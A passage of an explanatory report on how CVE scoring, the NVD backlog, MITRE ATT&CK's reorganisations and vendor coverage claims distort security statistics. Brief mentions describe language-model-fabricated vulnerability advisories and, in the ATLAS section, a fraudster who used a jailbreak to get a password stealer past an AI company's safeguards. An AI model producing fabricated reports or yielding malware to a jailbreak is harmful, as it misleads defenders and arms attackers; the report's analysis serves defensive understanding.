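In the comments under Stenberg's first post, a developer of the network program haproxy called CVE a "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer". He had seen people report trivial kernel bugs to add a line to their CVs, and guessed that only a quarter to a third of CVE entries concern security. He gave no data, and nobody knows whether the person who filed the curl entry wanted a line on a CV. Another commenter defended letting outsiders file entries, arguing that vendors would otherwise hide their flaws. MITRE and the NVD gained nothing from their decisions and gave reasons for them, so their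 part looks like poor judgement at worst.

In July 2026, a new account on the code-sharing site GitHub published 55 security advisories, many of them for SQLite, a widely used database program. Berger (2026) reports in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that the security company JFrog found that 54 were fabricated, probably by a language model. One described errors on lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines in the version concerned. Another attributed a fix to a release that had not changed the relevant file. JFrog ran the attack code from six of the advisories, and none of it caused a crash.

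The NVD nevertheless listed two of the six at 9.8. Although one of these bugs did not exist, the software company Red Hat scored it 10.0, then lowered the score to 7.6 the next day. Berger notes that no step in the process required anyone to reproduce a flaw. According to Coopersmith's *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026), MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its findings.

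Whoever posted the advisories evidently had not tested them, which was reckless. The poster may have been trying to collect identifiers, experimenting on the CVE system or trusting a chatbot too much. Deliberate gaming is plausible, but the account's owner and motive are unknown.

### Vendors that number and score their own flaws

The Linux kernel project published a large number of CVE entries after it became a numbering authority in February 2024, although a vendor that is also an authority might be expected to keep its count low. It published 4,325 that year, the third-largest total of any authority, according to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*, and ranked first in 2025.

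The Linux kernel team assigns a CVE number to every bug fix that it identifies as potentially relevant to security. The kernel documentation describes the team as "overly cautious" because the kernel controls everything else on a computer, so almost any bug in it might help an attacker. When developers fix a bug, often nobody can tell how an attacker could use it.

Many Linux CVE entries exist because some users configure the kernel to stop the whole machine whenever it issues a warning. On such a machine, a bug that lets an ordinary user trigger a warning also lets that user shut the system down. *Linux CVE assignment process* (2026) puts the number of embedded systems with this setting at a few billion and states that the number of CVE entries would "greatly drop" without it.

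Critics suspected the team of "malicious compliance", meaning following the rules in a way designed to make CVE useless. They had some grounds, because LWN, a Linux news site, had paraphrased Kroah-Hartman in 2019 as raising the option to "burn them down" by requesting a CVE number for every patch. But the team's defenders replied that it had assigned 863 identifiers for 16,514 changes between versions 6.7.1 and 6.8.9, or about 5 percent, when a team that wanted to flood the list could have assigned far more.

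The suspicion returned when the project published 432 entries in two days in July 2026. Kroah-Hartman explained that the team had cleared a review backlog from six weeks of conferences and holidays. Anyone plotting daily totals would have mistaken the cleared backlog for a security crisis.

The CVE Program's rules partly support the kernel team's caution. They advise assigning an identifier when an authority can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, so that people can at least discuss the issue. The 2019 remark shows hostility to the system, but the team's practice since 2024 looks mainly like a strict and openly stated judgement about risk. However, this practice makes Linux's total useless for comparison with a vendor's total if the vendor assigns identifiers only to flaws it knows attackers can exploit.

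The same rules could also let a vendor assign too few identifiers. A vendor that is an authority usually decides first whether a reported flaw deserves one. If it decides that an unpublished report describes no vulnerability, the researcher has to start a dispute. Stenberg wanted curl to become an authority partly to prevent bogus entries and inflated scores, but a vendor that wanted to hide real flaws might give the same reason.

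Curl's low ratings for its own flaws show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell fair scoring from self-serving scoring. Its developers rated one flaw from 2023 low, while the NVD gave it 9.8 and later 7.5, as Stenberg complained on social media. In December 2024 they rated another low, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 9.1, according to Stenberg (2024) in *Daniel's week*. The person who found the second flaw also called the 9.1 wrong, even though they could have taken credit for a critical discovery, and CISA later corrected the score.

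Stenberg's deeper objection in *CVSS is dead to us* is that people use curl in so many different environments that no single number describes the danger to all of them. Heise online's *Vulnerability assessment* reports that curl instead uses its own four severity levels. But refusing to issue a CVSS score doesn't prevent a vulnerability from getting one, because CISA adds scores to entries that lack them.

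### Acting on a cut-off score

Scores matter most to buyers, auditors and security teams that treat every flaw above a certain number as urgent. A company with a cut-off of 7.0 would have rushed to deal with curl's retry bug in August 2023, then dropped it once the NVD lowered the score, though the program had not changed.

Another commenter on Stenberg's blog had worked on an open-source project that used many outside libraries. Corporate users ran scanners on it and demanded fixes for every library with an open CVE entry. The commenter recalled about 50 such complaints in four years, none about a flaw that an attacker could exploit in the project. The users were not cheating either. Checking off a scanner result is much quicker than working out whether a program ever runs the faulty code.

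Geer and Roytman tested how well severity scores identify the flaws that attackers use. They compared vulnerability scans with records of attacks from June to August 2013, which involved 135 CVE entries. A flaw picked at random had about a 2 percent chance of appearing in the attack records. The chance was 3.5 percent for flaws with a version 2 score of 10, and 28 percent for flaws with attack code in both Exploit-DB and Metasploit, two public collections.

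The scans and the attack records came from different organisations, which weakens the result, and Roytman's employer sold a product for predicting such risks. Still, the eight-to-one gap is large enough to suggest that a cut-off score alone is a poor way to choose what to fix. A cut-off also gives researchers and vendors a reason to argue over tenths of a point.

### The National Vulnerability Database falls behind

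For years the NVD tried to analyse every CVE entry, which gave analysts a second opinion on severity from outside the vendor. A large backlog began to build up in early 2024. NIST (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not catch up.

On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every vulnerability entry. It still lists them all, but promptly adds details only to those that meet its priority criteria. It moved its backlog of entries published before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled". None of these were in the government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, because NIST had always dealt with those first. NIST also stopped routinely giving its own severity score to entries that the numbering authority had already scored,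 although users can ask for one.

An entry without an NVD score may now be harmless, or it may be dangerous and not yet reviewed. The change will spare projects like curl some inflated scores, but it also removes a regular check on vendors that score their own flaws too low.

Changes in who supplies missing scores can also distort severity trends. In Epoch AI's data, newly published critical vulnerabilities rose 45 percent, from 202 in December 2023 to 292 in January 2024, while total entries fell slightly. Over the same period, entries with unknown severity fell from 802 to 6. The most likely explanation is that outside organisations such as CISA had scored the later entries, so some flaws that would otherwise have been counted as "unknown" were counted as critical.

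### AI and the totals for 2026

The NVD changed its policy just before the number of entries began to rise much faster. Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to about 106,000 entries for January to November 2026, compared with about 47,800 for all of 2025. November's 17,223 entries were more than four times the monthly average for 2025.

FIRST's prediction of 43,757 entries for the whole year was far too low. By the end of April, the count was 46 percent higher than forecast for that date. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) raised the prediction to 65,632, but the actual total passed that in September.

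Gamblin attributed the early excess almost entirely to two organisations that had greatly increased their output, and wrote that software had not suddenly become less secure. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that growth in monthly entries had already sped up in October 2022, before AI tools could have contributed much. So part of the rise continues an older trend, and part comes from changes in reporting.

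AI tools probably explain most of the later rise in CVEs. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities on its own, and gave trusted partners access. By May 22, according to Anthropic, it had helped find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity bugs, many of them not yet public. The monthly CVE total fell slightly from March to April, then climbed steeply from May to October. That delay makes sense if vendors needed time to fix the flaws before publishing them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery.

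The 54 fabricated reports that JFrog exposed are about one in 2,000 of the year's entries, so fabrication explains very little of the increase unless many others have gone unnoticed. The Linux kernel team's practice of assigning numbers generously also explains little, because Linux accounted for only about 7 percent of the entries in the first half of the year.

The kernel is nevertheless a useful test of the effect of AI, because its team has followed much the same stated policy since 2024. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) reports that versions in the 6.x series fixed an average of about 500 CVE entries each. The figure passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and was close to 2,000 by September 2026. Kroah-Hartman said that the number of issues found by language models was still rising and that the team would need at least 18 months to work through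 them. Most of those bugs were probably in the kernel long before any tool could find them so quickly.

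## How ATT&CK divides attacker behaviour and redraws its categories

An intruder who gets into a company's network through a software flaw still has to find passwords, reach other machines and copy the data out. The CVE list covers the flaw but not these later steps. MITRE catalogues them in ATT&CK, which has sorted its entries into categories since its first public release.

ATT&CK began as a tool for exercises inside MITRE. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX in a working part of its own corporate network. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes how one team imitated known hacking groups there while another tried to spot them in data the computers recorded. The researchers assumed that some intruders would always get in, and wanted to know how well they could detect them afterwards. Both teams therefore needed a shared list of what real intruders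 do. The first version of ATT&CK, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows networks. MITRE published ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques, and later added Macs, Linux, phones, cloud services and industrial control systems.

This history still affects how MITRE divides attacker behaviour. MITRE is more likely to give two actions separate entries if defenders would need different methods to detect or stop them.

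### Four levels of detail

Every entry belongs to a hierarchy. The theft of passwords from a Windows computer, an example that MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* also uses, looks like this:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's immediate goal | Credential Access: stealing account names and passwords |
| Technique | A general means of reaching the goal | OS Credential Dumping: copying login details that the operating system has stored |
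| Sub-technique | A more specific means | LSASS Memory: copying them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that checks logins |
| Procedure | What one attacker actually did | APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, ran the program Mimikatz against LSASS memory |

A single procedure can include several techniques. Suppose APT28 uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into LSASS and read passwords from its memory. According to Strom and colleagues, this procedure includes three distinct behaviours: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. A tally of techniques would therefore count this one theft three times.

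A technique can also come under several tactics, which MITRE treats as tags. In 2020 Process Injection came under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, because attackers use it to hide and to gain higher permissions. Anyone who adds up the techniques under each tactic will count it twice.

Sometimes the right label depends on the attacker's motive. ATT&CK classes deleting files as File Deletion if the intruder did it to cover their tracks, and as Data Destruction if they did it to harm the victim. An analyst who knows only that files are missing may have to guess which label applies.

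The amount of detail in a report also affects how an attack is labelled, as it did for CVE's editors. If a report doesn't reveal which sub-technique the attacker used, the analyst should record only the parent technique. Strom and colleagues also tell analysts not to guess at missing details. For example, web traffic normally uses port 80, but an analyst shouldn't record that port unless the report mentions it, because attackers sometimes use others. Two identical attacks can therefore get different labels if one investigator gave more detail than the other.

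### Behaviour that nobody has reported

MITRE bases ATT&CK on observed behaviour, drawn mainly from public reports of real incidents. A new behaviour therefore usually has no entry until someone reports it. MITRE updates the catalogue about twice a year, so the entry may not appear until the next release.

Strom and colleagues acknowledge that organisations never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. To compensate, MITRE can accept private evidence that attackers use a technique if the technique is already public, and it gives some weight to circumstantial evidence. It also adds techniques published by red teams, specialists who attack a network with its owner's permission, because real attackers often copy them. But it does not accept leaked or classified material as a basis for its threat intelligence.

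These sources skew the catalogue towards what security companies investigate and publish. Christey and Martin found the same selection and publication biases in vulnerability databases. ATT&CK concentrates on persistent, targeted groups, many of them spies, so it probably underrepresents ordinary criminals. Fewer reports cover targeted groups attacking Linux and Mac computers, and MITRE sometimes relies on more general evidence there. A technique with fifty recorded examples may be more common than one with five, or just easier for investigators to notice.

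Until 2019, ATT&CK had no tactic for attacks that destroy data or disrupt systems. Its tactics described the steps of an intruder who wanted to steal information. An analyst could map how a ransomware gang got into a hospital's network, but had no tactic for the encryption that shut the hospital down. MITRE added the Impact tactic in 2019 in response to ransomware, disk-wiping malware and similar attacks.

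### What counts as a separate technique

When MITRE's staff learn of a new behaviour, they can add a technique, add a sub-technique under an existing one, or broaden an existing entry to include it. They compare the behaviour with existing entries on six points:

- what the attacker achieves
- how the attacker does it
- who uses it, and whether different groups use it differently
- what it requires, such as particular files or permissions
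- what a defender has to monitor to detect it
- what would prevent it

No formula combines the six. Strom and colleagues call the process "as much of an art as it is a science" and illustrate it with two kinds of injection.

In process injection, an attacker makes a legitimate running program execute malicious code. Most variations follow the same steps, and detecting them requires monitoring programs as they run. Prevention is difficult because harmless software uses the same functions. MITRE decided that these traits made process injection distinctive enough to be a technique, with the variations as sub-techniques.

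SQL injection, the database attack from the CVE examples, is very common but does not have its own technique in ATT&CK. MITRE regards it as one way of exploiting a flaw in a public website. Its variations do not call for fundamentally different detection or prevention, so MITRE mentions it under a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application.

CVE's editors, by contrast, counted SQL injections and buffer overflows separately. That division helps a programmer, who has to fix each differently, but is less useful to someone watching a network for intruders.

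### The 2020 reorganisation

As the catalogue grew, its techniques came to range from very broad ones to single narrow behaviours. There were also so many that users found the catalogue hard to display and understand. Tripwire criticised the content as ad hoc and called for a more principled structure. In 2020 MITRE introduced sub-techniques to bring the techniques to a similar level of generality and reduce their number. Sub-techniques also let MITRE record a new variation without redefining the technique above it.

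Tripwire (2020) gives the new totals as 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques. Some old techniques were kept, while others were turned into sub-techniques, merged or removed. One new technique, Hijack Execution Flow, covers 11 ways to make a computer run an attacker's code in place of the intended program.

The change made older counts hard to compare with newer ones. If a hacking group had used three narrow techniques that MITRE then placed under one parent, its total would fall from three to one, even though its methods had not changed. An analyst could avoid the drop by counting sub-techniques, but not every technique has them. Strom and colleagues cite Two-Factor Authentication Interception as one that had no natural subdivisions.

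### The end of Defense Evasion

Strom and colleagues expected tactics to stay "relatively static" because attackers' goals rarely change. But version 19, which MITRE released on April 28, 2026, retired Defense Evasion, the tactic for avoiding detection. That tactic had become very large. Y-Security's *TA0005 Defense Evasion*, a copy of the old entry, lists 47 techniques.

MITRE replaced it with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE defines Stealth as hiding or imitating normal activity while leaving the defences intact. An intruder might, for example, disguise malware as an ordinary Windows program. Defense Impairment means interfering with the defences themselves, for example by switching off the antivirus software, so that defenders, in MITRE's words, "can't see or trust what's happening".

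D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reports that a MITRE speaker at ATT&CKcon 6.0 explained the change by saying that attackers evade defences throughout an attack, so evasion is not a distinct goal in the way that stealing passwords is. This is not entirely convincing, because an intruder may also hide throughout an attack, yet Stealth is now a tactic. A better reason for the split is that the two problems need different fixes. Security tools that work but miss an intruder need better detection rules, while tools that an intruder can switch off need protection.

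MITRE had split a tactic for a similar reason before. Exfiltration, which means getting data out of a network, originally included gathering the data. MITRE made Collection a separate tactic because the two steps happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places.

The border between the new tactics is not always clear. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) notes that some techniques appear in both. The treatment of logs is especially confusing:

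| What the attacker does | Tactic in version 19 |
|---|---|
| Deletes the history of commands typed on a computer | Stealth |
| Stops the computer from recording that history | Defense Impairment |
| Deletes the system logs of a Linux or Mac computer | Defense Impairment |
| Exploits a flaw to suppress logging | Stealth, under "Exploitation for Stealth" |

The last row is hard to reconcile with MITRE's definition of Stealth, which excludes compromising the feeds defenders use for monitoring. MITRE also has a technique called Exploitation for Defense Impairment, so two careful analysts could easily classify the same attack under different tactics.

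### One identifier with two meanings

Each tactic and technique has a name and an identifier. MITRE reused Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, for Stealth and gave Defense Impairment a new one, TA0112.

MITRE also retired technique T1562, Impair Defenses, which had covered actions ranging from disabling firewalls to blocking software updates. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for customers of its security monitoring software, explains that MITRE merged T1562 and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685, and gave the other sub-techniques new identifiers under Defense Impairment. MITRE moved most of the remaining Defense Evasion techniques to one of the two new tactics, and a few to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

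The change created work for anyone who had built on the old categories. Security teams write detection rules, which raise an alert when a computer does something suspicious, and many label each rule with ATT&CK identifiers. Elastic updated the labels on its own rules automatically, but customers had to revise the rules they had written themselves. Replacing T1562 mostly meant looking up the new identifier. For each remaining Defense Evasion rule, somebody had to decide whether the behaviour was a way of avoiding detection or of disabling a defence.

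Customers also had to check their saved searches, charts and reports. Each alert in Elastic's software stores the label its rule had when the alert was created, so relabelling the rule does not change old alerts. A search for TA0005 can therefore return Defense Evasion alerts from before the change and Stealth alerts from after it.

In an invented example, a company gets 100 alerts labelled Defense Evasion in April. Its staff then relabel their rules, and in June exactly the same attacks cause 100 alerts. Of these, 55 now belong only to Stealth, 30 only to Defense Impairment, 10 to both and 5 to Execution.

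| What the chart counts | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts with the identifier TA0005 | 100 | 65 |
| Alerts with the name "Defense Evasion" | 100 | 0 |
| Alerts with the identifier TA0112 | 0 | 40 |
| TA0005 and TA0112 added together | 100 | 105 |
| Alerts with either identifier, each counted once | 100 | 95 |

The chart of TA0005 falls by 35 percent, but as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) puts it, "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28." If the chart is still titled "Defense Evasion", a manager might wrongly conclude that attackers have become less evasive or that a new security product is working.

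This category drift is easy to miss in the chart that uses TA0005, because it continues with a plausible number. The chart that uses the name drops to zero, so somebody will probably investigate. Elastic suggests searching for both identifiers to keep old and new alerts in one view. That nearly works in this example, but it misses the five alerts that moved to Execution. The date of the drop also depends on when each company relabels its rules, so two companies facing the same attacks could show it in different months.

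Anyone with records at the level of techniques can still compare most counts from before and after Defense Evasion was split. For instance, the sub-technique Hidden Files and Directories is still T1564.001, although MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2020) now gives its tactic as Stealth, so a count of it means much the same as before. But if a company has published only a total for Defense Evasion, outsiders can't divide it between the new tactics, because they don't know what the attackers did in each case.

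MITRE publishes what an analyst needs for the repair, including old versions of the catalogue and detailed lists of changes, one of which software can read. Its ATT&CK Sync website, which it upgraded with Microsoft, Citigroup and other companies (MITRE, 2025), shows the differences between any two versions. Analysts can use these tools only if a report names the version it used. MITRE's *Published Projects* warns that projects built on ATT&CK usually depend on the version current at the time and quickly fall behind.

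### A catalogue that keeps growing

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April lists 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for enterprise networks in version 19 of ATT&CK. Less than six months later, on October 13, MITRE released version 20, with 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (*Updates*, October 2026). Some of the added techniques involve AI. MITRE also brought back a technique for mobile phones that it had retired after version 11.

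Since the 2020 reorganisation, the number of enterprise techniques has grown by about 46 percent and the number of sub-techniques by about 76 percent. Attackers have invented new methods since then, but part of the growth comes from better reporting, wider scope and decisions to split entries. A company that publishes how many different techniques it saw each year may therefore report an increase even if its attackers did nothing new.

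### Who decides on changes

Anyone can propose an entry, but MITRE's staff decide what goes into ATT&CK, and they credit the contributors. Contributors to version 19 include employees of security companies, banks and government agencies. One is Blake Strom, who was lead author on the 2018 design paper and now works at Microsoft.

On February 25, 2026, MITRE (2026) announced an advisory council on strategy, content, methods and quality standards. MITRE calls the council independent, but two of its 12 members work for MITRE. Six others come from companies that sell security products or services: Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike, Recorded Future, Huntress and Tidal Cyber. The other four are from JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Purdue University.

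The council has no governing authority, and MITRE promises only to consider its recommendations. The council did not originate the split of Defense Evasion, because MITRE had already presented it the previous October. The vendors on the council know a great deal about attacks, but they have a commercial interest in how MITRE defines the categories, because security companies advertise how much of ATT&CK their products cover.

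Because MITRE alone decides on the categories, everyone who uses version 20 has the same 15 tactics, and MITRE can correct a bad category without getting hundreds of organisations to agree. But users have to follow changes they may not have wanted. In a 2022 survey that MITRE cites, more than 80 percent of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy, so many of them probably had labels to revise after version 19.

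### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

MITRE also runs ATLAS, which has a similar layout of tactics and techniques but covers attacks on AI systems. These include prompt injection, corrupting a model's training data, and copying a model by querying it many times. ATT&CK mainly covers intrusions into computer networks, whether or not the intruder uses AI.

Classifying everything the bank fraudster from the first section did would require both catalogues. ATT&CK covers his lure emails and password stealer, but the jailbreak he used to get the stealer belongs in ATLAS. An AI company that mapped his account's activity only to ATT&CK might describe his attack on the bank's customers in detail and leave out how he got past the company's own safeguards.

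## When ATT&CK coverage became a sales figure

Security teams label their detection rules with ATT&CK techniques, which helps them understand alerts. Anyone can also count these labels to calculate a product's coverage, which is the percentage of ATT&CK techniques for which it has at least one rule.

ATT&CK coverage figures appeal to buyers, who can't easily test a product against real intruders. Most leading vendors also keep their detection rules secret. In a 2020 survey, 57 percent of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge the products they had installed. Consultants audit their clients' coverage, and insurers may start to consider it when they set premiums.

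In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) counted at least 19 security companies that had used ATT&CK in their advertising. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told them that customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90 percent coverage to mean "90% secure".

### Coverage in four sets of rules

Virkud and colleagues examined the rules that three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, use to detect intrusions, along with those in Sigma, a free collection with hundreds of contributors. They copied all four sets in October 2022 and compared them with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques for enterprise networks. They left out sub-techniques because the vendors did not commonly use them as labels.

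One Carbon Black rule looks for use of the Windows program wevtutil to clear a computer's logs, and ignores a few commands that administrators often run for legitimate reasons. The rule is labeled with the ATT&CK technique Indicator Removal, and it alone is enough for Carbon Black to count as covering that technique.

| Rule set | Rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage from high-scoring rules only |
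|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (by severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (by risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (by risk) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% (by criticality) |

The last column is included because vendors do not expect customers to take every alert equally seriously. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which combines the damage an attack could do with the chance that the alert is real. When the researchers removed the rules with low and medium scores, coverage fell by about half in both products.

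Many of the removed rules detect activity that is weak evidence of an attack. One Splunk rule raises an alert whenever somebody runs curl or wget, two ordinary programs for downloading files. Splunk gave it a risk score of 1 out of 100, but it still counts as coverage of Ingress Tool Transfer, the technique of bringing hacking tools into a network.

The size of the drop depends on the score used. Carbon Black had no risk score, so the researchers filtered its rules by severity, which reflects only the possible damage. Its 46 percent is therefore not comparable with Splunk's 25 percent. When the researchers instead kept the Splunk rules with high confidence scores, meaning those whose alerts were most likely to be real, Splunk's coverage was also 46 percent.

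Coverage also counts each technique once, no matter how many rules a product has for it. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers use trusted Windows programs to run malicious code, while about a tenth of techniques had a single rule.

### The 53 techniques without a rule

Fifty-three of the techniques, or 27.7 percent of the catalogue, had no rule in any of the three commercial products. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and worked out the likely reasons why each had no rule, sometimes more than one per technique.

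The researchers concluded that the available detection methods were ineffective for 21 techniques, and MITRE itself warns of this for 14 of them. Some malware, for instance, checks that it has reached the intended victim's computer before doing anything harmful. MITRE suggests watching for programs that gather information about the system, but many harmless programs do that too.

Other techniques happen outside the computers that these products monitor. Thirteen involve other systems, such as cloud servers, and eight involve third-party websites and services. For example, an attacker who studies a company's staff on social media leaves no trace on the company's laptops.

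Nine techniques depend on the customer's own applications and settings, which a vendor can't know when it writes rules for all its customers. The researchers also judged the suggested detection too vague for nine techniques, gave some less common reasons, and found no explanation for two. The vendors did not explain their choices, so these reasons are the researchers' informed guesses.

A vendor could cover some of these techniques by writing bad rules. In Search Victim-Owned Websites, for example, attackers look for useful information on a victim's own website. An alert for every visit to a customer's public website would technically cover this technique, but it would give the security team far too many false alarms. The three vendors had left about half the catalogue uncovered, even though a higher figure would have helped their marketing. This is evidence that they didn't write rules mainly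 to raise their scores, although the low-risk rules did raise them.

Together, the three products covered 138 techniques, or 72 percent. That total would support advising a company with one of the products to buy another only if the vendors used the labels in the same way.

### One behaviour, several labels

Virkud and colleagues checked this by searching the rule descriptions for named threats, such as malware, hacking groups and CVE entries. They found 37 threats that at least two of the commercial products named, and compared the technique labels on the relevant rules.

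For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a label. The labels matched perfectly for only one threat. The products attached 296 labels to the threats in total and agreed on 37 of those labels, or 12.5 percent.

Some of the disagreement may be harmless. The rules for the criminal group FIN7 had 14 different labels with no overlap, but each vendor may have written rules for a different part of the group's activity. The researchers therefore also looked for rules that the same event would trigger.

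Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. The rules were identical except for one extra command option in Splunk's. Elastic labelled its rule Application Layer Protocol, under the tactic Command and Control, which covers communication with computers that the attacker has taken over. Splunk labelled its rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under the tactic Exfiltration, which covers stealing data. The same activity might therefore lead an analyst using Elastic to think that an intruder was giving the computer instructions, and one using Splunk to think that the intruder was stealing data.

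The vendors also disagreed about CVE-2021-4034, a flaw in a Linux program that lets an attacker gain higher permissions. Carbon Black labelled it Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism. Splunk and Elastic labelled it Exploitation for Privilege Escalation, and Elastic added Hijack Execution Flow. The CVE identifier made it clear that all three meant the same flaw, but MITRE describes the first two techniques so similarly that either label is reasonable.

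When the researchers showed MITRE their results, one staff member replied that the inconsistency may not be a problem and that the diversity could even be positive. This is a fair answer for an experienced analyst who reads the alert itself and uses the label as a hint. It doesn't help a buyer comparing two vendors' totals, because those totals depend on how each vendor chose its labels.

### Equal coverage and unequal protection

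Two products can have the same ATT&CK coverage but protect a customer very differently, because a technique includes many procedures and a rule that detects any one of them counts as covering the technique. Suppose Product A looks for the password stealer Mimikatz by name, while Product B looks for any unfamiliar program that reads stored passwords from memory. Both cover the technique OS Credential Dumping, but an intruder who renames Mimikatz would get past only Product A.

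Conversely, two products can react to nearly the same events but get credit for different techniques, as with the nslookup rules. Credit also depends on how many techniques a vendor lists for each rule. One Splunk rule, which detects certain Windows programs starting PowerShell, had six technique labels. Another vendor could have given the same rule one label and received credit for only one technique. About 15 percent of the commercial rules had more than one technique label.

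An AI company could make a similar claim by announcing that it had a classifier for every category in its usage policy. Readers still wouldn't know how much of the misuse in each category the classifier caught or how often it flagged harmless requests.

Coverage is more useful inside a single organisation. A hospital security team worried about ransomware can find relevant techniques that have no rule, then check whether a rule with a different label would catch them anyway. If a technique has a rule, the team can try the technique on a test computer to see whether an alert appears. The labels also help explain alerts and past incidents, which is the use the risk assessors valued.

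The study's percentages are out of date. The vendors have had four years to change their rules, and version 20 of ATT&CK has 227 techniques, up from 191. Carbon Black's 105 techniques would be only 46 percent of the larger catalogue even if all its old labels were still valid, and some are not. Impair Defenses, one of the ten techniques with the most rules in the study, no longer exists.

### What the ATT&CK Evaluations measure

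MITRE also tests products directly in a programme called ATT&CK Evaluations, which vendors volunteer for. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's staff choose a known hacking group and study its methods through public reports and malware samples. They then build tools that imitate the group's and carry out a complete break-in on a mock company network while the vendors' products monitor it.

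The results show what each product did at each step of the attack. In an earlier round, "telemetry" meant that the product made the activity visible without raising an alert, and "technique" meant that it identified the activity as a particular ATT&CK technique.

Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* argues that the second result is often no better than the first. One step in that round was File and Directory Discovery, which means looking through folders. Employees do this all day, so a security team may prefer a searchable record to an alert every time. A product that detects every technique in the test may produce constant false alarms in a real office.

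In 2024 MITRE started recording the number of alerts and tested whether products could distinguish attacks from harmless activity. MITRE quoted William Booth, who managed the programme, as saying that some vendors had "higher false-positive rates than detection rates".

The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. MITRE (2025) reports that it was the first round to include attacks on cloud systems and the first to cover reconnaissance, the stage in which attackers gather information about a victim. MITRE also put more weight on whether a product could block an attack.

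One of the protection tests consisted entirely of harmless activity. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test, which involved changes to the systems that manage logins, because it was too hard to tell an attacker's changes from an administrator's.

CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of alerts in each detection scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. This was partly because the vendors counted differently. Forrester explains that those with few alerts grouped related events into one case, so they had not necessarily detected less. Ranking the products by number of alerts, whether more or fewer is treated as better, would therefore mostly reflect how they group events.

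### How vendors arrived at 100 percent

MITRE does not rank the products or give an overall score. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that the programme began partly because other testing organisations used different scoring methods, which led to inconsistent results. But MITRE left readers to decide which of its many results mattered, so vendors could choose a measure that suited them.

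Palo Alto Networks advertised "100% technique-level detections" in the two rounds before 2025. Field Effect (2026), a smaller security company, said it had "delivered actionable detections across 100% of attack steps" in 2024. Both claims may be true, but Palo Alto Networks was counting alerts that identified the technique, while Field Effect was counting alerts that somebody could act on.

Neither claim means the product covers all of ATT&CK. The 2024 round used 14 techniques from North Korean hackers, 16 from the ransomware group CL0P and 31 from the ransomware group LockBit. Even with no overlap, that is 61 techniques, less than a third of the catalogue. A perfect result also covers only the procedures MITRE used, and a detection rate doesn't include false alarms.

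SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised buyers not to trust claims of 100 percent. She said a vendor making such a claim has probably shown only its favourable results, used settings that would be unrealistic in a real company, or treated the test as a competition. Several of the 2025 participants still advertised 100 percent in particular categories, but unlike some vendors in earlier years, they avoided declaring themselves the winner.

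MITRE usually replies that the evaluations "do not rank vendors" and are meant to help each organisation find a product that fits its needs. Its vice president Wen Masters compared them to a safety certificate for builders and called them "a mark of readiness, not recognition". Clancy warned against comparing results from different years, because MITRE imitates different attackers each time. In its guidance on ATT&CK, MITRE also tells users not to treat the techniques as a checklist or shout "Bingo" when they have covered one.

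This advice is sensible, but buyers are more likely to see the advertisement than the guidance. Virkud and colleagues thought it unfair to blame MITRE for most of the misuse, since MITRE had advised against it, but they asked MITRE to do more to explain how people should and should not use ATT&CK. Marketing staff at one vendor in the study welcomed the results as a way to counter the emphasis on coverage in analysts' product reports.

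### The 2025 withdrawals

Participation fell from about 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Three large companies publicly withdrew from the 2025 round, Microsoft on June 13, then SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks on September 12.

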